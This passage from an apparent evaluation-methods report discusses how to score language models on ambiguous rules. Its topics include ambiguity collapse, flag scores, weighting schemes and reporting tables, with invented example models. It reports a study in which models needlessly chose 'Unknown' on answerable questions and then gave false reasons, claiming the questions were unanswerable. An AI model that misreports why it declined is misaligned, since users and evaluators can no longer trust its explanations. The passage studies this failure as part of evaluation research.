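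### Credit for calling an item open

None of the scores so far directly rewards a model for telling the user that competent readers disagree. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that not telling the user can be harmful. They use "ambiguity collapse" to mean that a model settles on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion through which people normally work out what such terms mean.

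One example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues is close to a rule-interpretation item. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue, instead of reviewing every book by hand, to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes-or-no answer hides this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the user may need a short explanation of why the case could go either way.

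They describe two losses that correspond roughly to the two kinds of item, although they deliberately do not separate vagueness from other ambiguity for most of their argument. A user can lose sight of alternative interpretations, such as the reading on which a vehicle has to carry people. A user can also lose sight of the grey area itself, as when a model calls a 25 kg dog large in the same tone as a 60 kg one. (They include cases that fit none of the available categories under the second loss, and some open-texture items are like that.)

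Consistency does not protect against either loss. He et al. treated disagreement between judge models as a problem to reduce by clarifying the rules or prescribing an interpretive strategy. Gur-Arieh et al. reply that the disagreement partly reflects differences among reasonable people, and that unanimous judges could be worse because they would create the illusion of a single correct reading. Whether these remedies are a mistake depends on who applies them. A park authority that decides to keep robots out and clarifies its rule is exercising its own authority, but when a model silently settles the question for thousands of parks, nobody accountable has made the decision.

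Still, Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful, and they object only when the choice causes one of the harms they list. An attendant with a robot at the gate needs a verdict, while the council needs to know that the rule is unclear so that it can change the rule. It therefore makes sense to let a model give both a verdict and a flag that the rule is unclear, and to score them separately. The grading rules of *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models recognise questions they should not simply answer, already allow something like this. On an ambiguous question, a model gets credit if it acknowledges that several interpretations are possible, and it may also answer under each one.

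The danger is that a model will learn to call everything open. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, show how easily this happens. They gave three small commercial models true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer, and added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, such as "Triangular", had nearly the same effect.

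When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had avoided. Guessing would give 50%. A model would also score about 66% if it could reliably answer a third of the questions and guessed the rest, so the models may have been unsure about many of them. But when asked why they had abstained, they cited the question being unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases, although every question was answerable. A model's statement that an item is open is therefore poor evidence that it is. An evaluator should first ask for the verdict without offering "open" as an option, then ask whether competent readers would disagree.

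The flag also needs testing on settled items. A simple score is

flag score = share of contested items flagged − share of settled items flagged.

The flag score is the share of ambiguous items a model flags minus the share of clear items it flags, so a model that flags everything or nothing scores 0. *HumblePRM* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, reports both shares. A Qwen model held back on 21.8% of ambiguous images before special training. Afterwards it held back on 91.1% of ambiguous images and 4.8% of clear ones, for a flag score of 86 points. A Gemma model with the same kind of training held back on only 38.8% of ambiguous images and 1.8% of clear ones, for a score of 37 points.

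Those results may be too optimistic, because the ambiguous and clear images came from different collections and a model could learn to recognise the collection. To avoid this problem with rule items, the evaluator should use the same rules for the ambiguous and clear items. For example, the evaluator can pair the ambiguous case of a 25 kg dog with the clear cases of 5 kg and 60 kg dogs, and the robot with a delivery van and a pram.

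Even a low false-alarm rate can make many of the flags wrong if most questions are settled. Suppose a park authority asks about 1,000 cases, of which 50 are contested. At the Qwen model's rates, it would get about 46 correct flags and 46 false ones, so half the flags would be wrong. The evaluator should estimate the share of contested cases in actual use before deciding how many false alarms are acceptable.

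A flag should also name what makes the item hard. "Reasonable people may disagree" fits any item, so it deserves no credit. A useful flag for the dog mentions that 25 kg is near the boundary of "large", and one for the robot mentions that readers may differ over whether a vehicle has to carry anyone. A grader who sees only the flag should be able to tell which of several items it belongs to. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) similarly argues that researchers should treat disagreement between readers as a sign of coexisting interpretations, and should model those interpretations as part of the task.

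Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention a content-moderation system, described by Dave Wilner, that raises flags without asking the model whether an item is open. The model judges a case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, people review the case and consider whether the policy needs rewording. The system makes good use of a fault, the model's sensitivity to wording, but it depends on the model having that fault. A model that answers "violated" to every wording of the robot item would never trigger a review, even though 12 of the 30 readers disagree with it.

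Real disputes offer another check on flags. Dong and colleagues report a study by Hall and Paschal (2026) in which a language model scored the clarity of contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In pairs where only one contract later led to a dispute, the scores identified that contract about 75% of the time. A park authority could likewise check whether the cases a model flagged were the ones people later appealed.

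### Combining the scores

Suppose two invented models take a small test consisting of the dog item and the robot item. Each gets the same results on both.

| | Uncertain model | Certain model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "violated" | 65% | 100% |
| Distance from the readers | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Majority share over nine wordings | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Rubric score | 40% | 80% |

To get one number, the evaluator first has to put the scores on a common scale. An obvious choice is 100 × (1 − distance), which gives the uncertain model 95 and the certain model 60. Their majority shares become 67 and 100, and their rubric scores stay at 40 and 80. The weighted averages are then:

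| Weights for distance, majority share and rubric | Uncertain model | Certain model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67 | 80 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 84 | 70 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 59 | 82 |

The second row puts most weight on the human distribution, as recommended for vague items, and the third puts most weight on reasons, as recommended for open-texture items. An evaluator who uses these weights will rank the uncertain model first on the dog item and the certain model first on the robot item, even though each model has the same results on both items.

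A longer test would have a similar problem, because the choice of items would decide which model came first. With these weights, if every item were like one of these two, the uncertain model would lead by 14 points on each vague item and trail by 23 on each open-texture item. It would come first overall only if more than about 62% of the items were vague. The match supports giving distance more weight on one kind of item than on the other, but it does not determine what the weights should be.

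The scale matters as much as the weights. Instead of subtracting the distance from 1, the evaluator could measure the improvement on a constant guess of 50%, as Hu and colleagues do. That guess is 0.10 away from the readers. These are the results with equal weights:

| Scale for distance | Distance scores (uncertain, certain) | Average for the uncertain model | Average for the certain model |
|---|---|---|---|
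| 100 × (1 − distance) | 95, 60 | 67 | 80 |
| Improvement on a constant guess | 50, −300 | 52 | −40 |
| The same, with negative scores raised to 0 | 50, 0 | 52 | 60 |

All three scales are defensible, but the higher-scoring model changes twice across them. Replacing the ordinary average with a geometric mean would change the last row again. The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so the certain model's zero makes its total 0, while the uncertain model gets 51. Libert and colleagues chose a geometric mean for their own four scores because they regard each as a necessary condition, so a model that completely fails one should not be able to make up for it elsewhere. That is reasonable for necessary conditions, but a model hardly needs to predict the public's reaction to a robot to apply the rule well.

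*Beyond Arrow* (2026) avoids choosing a scale by treating each metric as a voter that ranks the models. It points out that averaging assumes the differences between scores are meaningful, which is not true for some criteria. In the invented test, the certain model would win by two votes to one. But if the evaluator also reported Jensen-Shannon distance and the soft Brier score, the uncertain model would win by three votes to two, because those two metrics largely repeat what the original distance measures.

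Some rankings are more stable than this. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks 13 models on financial tasks by the average of nine metrics. Grouping the metrics differently, or using the median instead of the average, only swapped the models in eighth and ninth place. The study also drops each metric in turn and ranks the models again, which is a quick and useful check. In the invented test, dropping the distance leaves the certain model far ahead, at 90 to 53. Dropping the majority share cuts its lead to 2.5 points, and dropping the rubric puts the uncertain model ahead by less than one point. Because the winner depends on which score is dropped, an evaluator should not announce one.

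Part of the conflict comes from measuring two things with the same answers. If a model draws its verdicts at random and says "violated" exactly 60% of the time, it matches the readers perfectly, but its expected majority share over nine wordings is only 0.66, against 0.64 for coin flips. Libert and colleagues' measure of decisiveness makes the conflict explicit. On a single item, it is

decisiveness = 1 − 4p(1 − p),

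where p is the rate at which the model gives one of the two verdicts. It is 0.04 for the model that matches the readers and 1 for the certain model. They penalise rates near one half because such a model treats indistinguishable cases in opposite ways.

Asking the model to decide and to predict in separate questions removes the conflict, because one model could then have both a majority share of 9 of 9 and a distance of 0. The certain model's distance of 0.40 might come entirely from its verdicts, and it could still be excellent at predicting how readers divide. The evaluator should check this before comparing that model with the uncertain one.

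### A form of report

Reporting the scores separately is safer than combining them. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* groups its metrics by what each one measures, since metrics can rank models differently for good reason. The scores for the invented robot item could be reported as follows, starting with those that are most important for open-texture items according to the match.

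| Question | Value for comparison | Uncertain model | Certain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation meet the rubric's criteria? | 13% for a blank page | 40% | 80% |
| Do like cases get the same verdict? | Flip rate when the same item is repeated | Not tested | Not tested |
| Can the model predict readers with a stated approach? | 0.28 for giving 60% to both groups | Not tested | Not tested |
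| Does the verdict survive rewording? | 0.64 for coin flips | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| How far are the verdicts from the readers' split? | 0.07 for a perfect model, 0.10 for always 50% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Does the model flag contested items and not settled ones? | 0 for flagging everything | Not tested | Not tested |

The empty rows should stay in the report because they show that the certain model's advantage on the robot item is based on one explanation and on its stability under rewording. They also show that nobody has checked whether it would treat the next robot the same way. The comparison values matter too, because they show that the uncertain model's majority share is barely above chance and that its distance is smaller than a perfect model's average, probably by luck, since there are only two items.

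A report on a longer test needs three such tables, one each for vague, open-texture and mixed items. The table for vague items should have distance and order at the top. The evaluator should state above the tables what the model is for, who the readers were, and whether they gave first reactions or considered verdicts.

Averages across items can hide as much as averages across scores. In Libert and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a combined score of 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on a dilemma about disclosing a financial company's data policy. Its average over the three dilemmas was 0.61, which is far from both scores. Libert and colleagues recommend publishing a breakdown beside every total. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), which compares ways of setting up tests for language models, similarly recommends using several measures and reporting openly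 where they disagree.

Some users will want a single number because they have to choose one model. The evaluator can provide one if the users set the weights and the scale before seeing any results, based on what they need the model to do. The report should also include how far the weights would have to change to reverse the ranking. In the invented test, if the first scale is used and the other two scores split the remaining weight equally, the uncertain model wins when distance gets more than about 51% of the weight. A council that wants to anticipate complaints about its signs might well give distance more weight than that, while one that wants help deciding appeals would probably give it far less.
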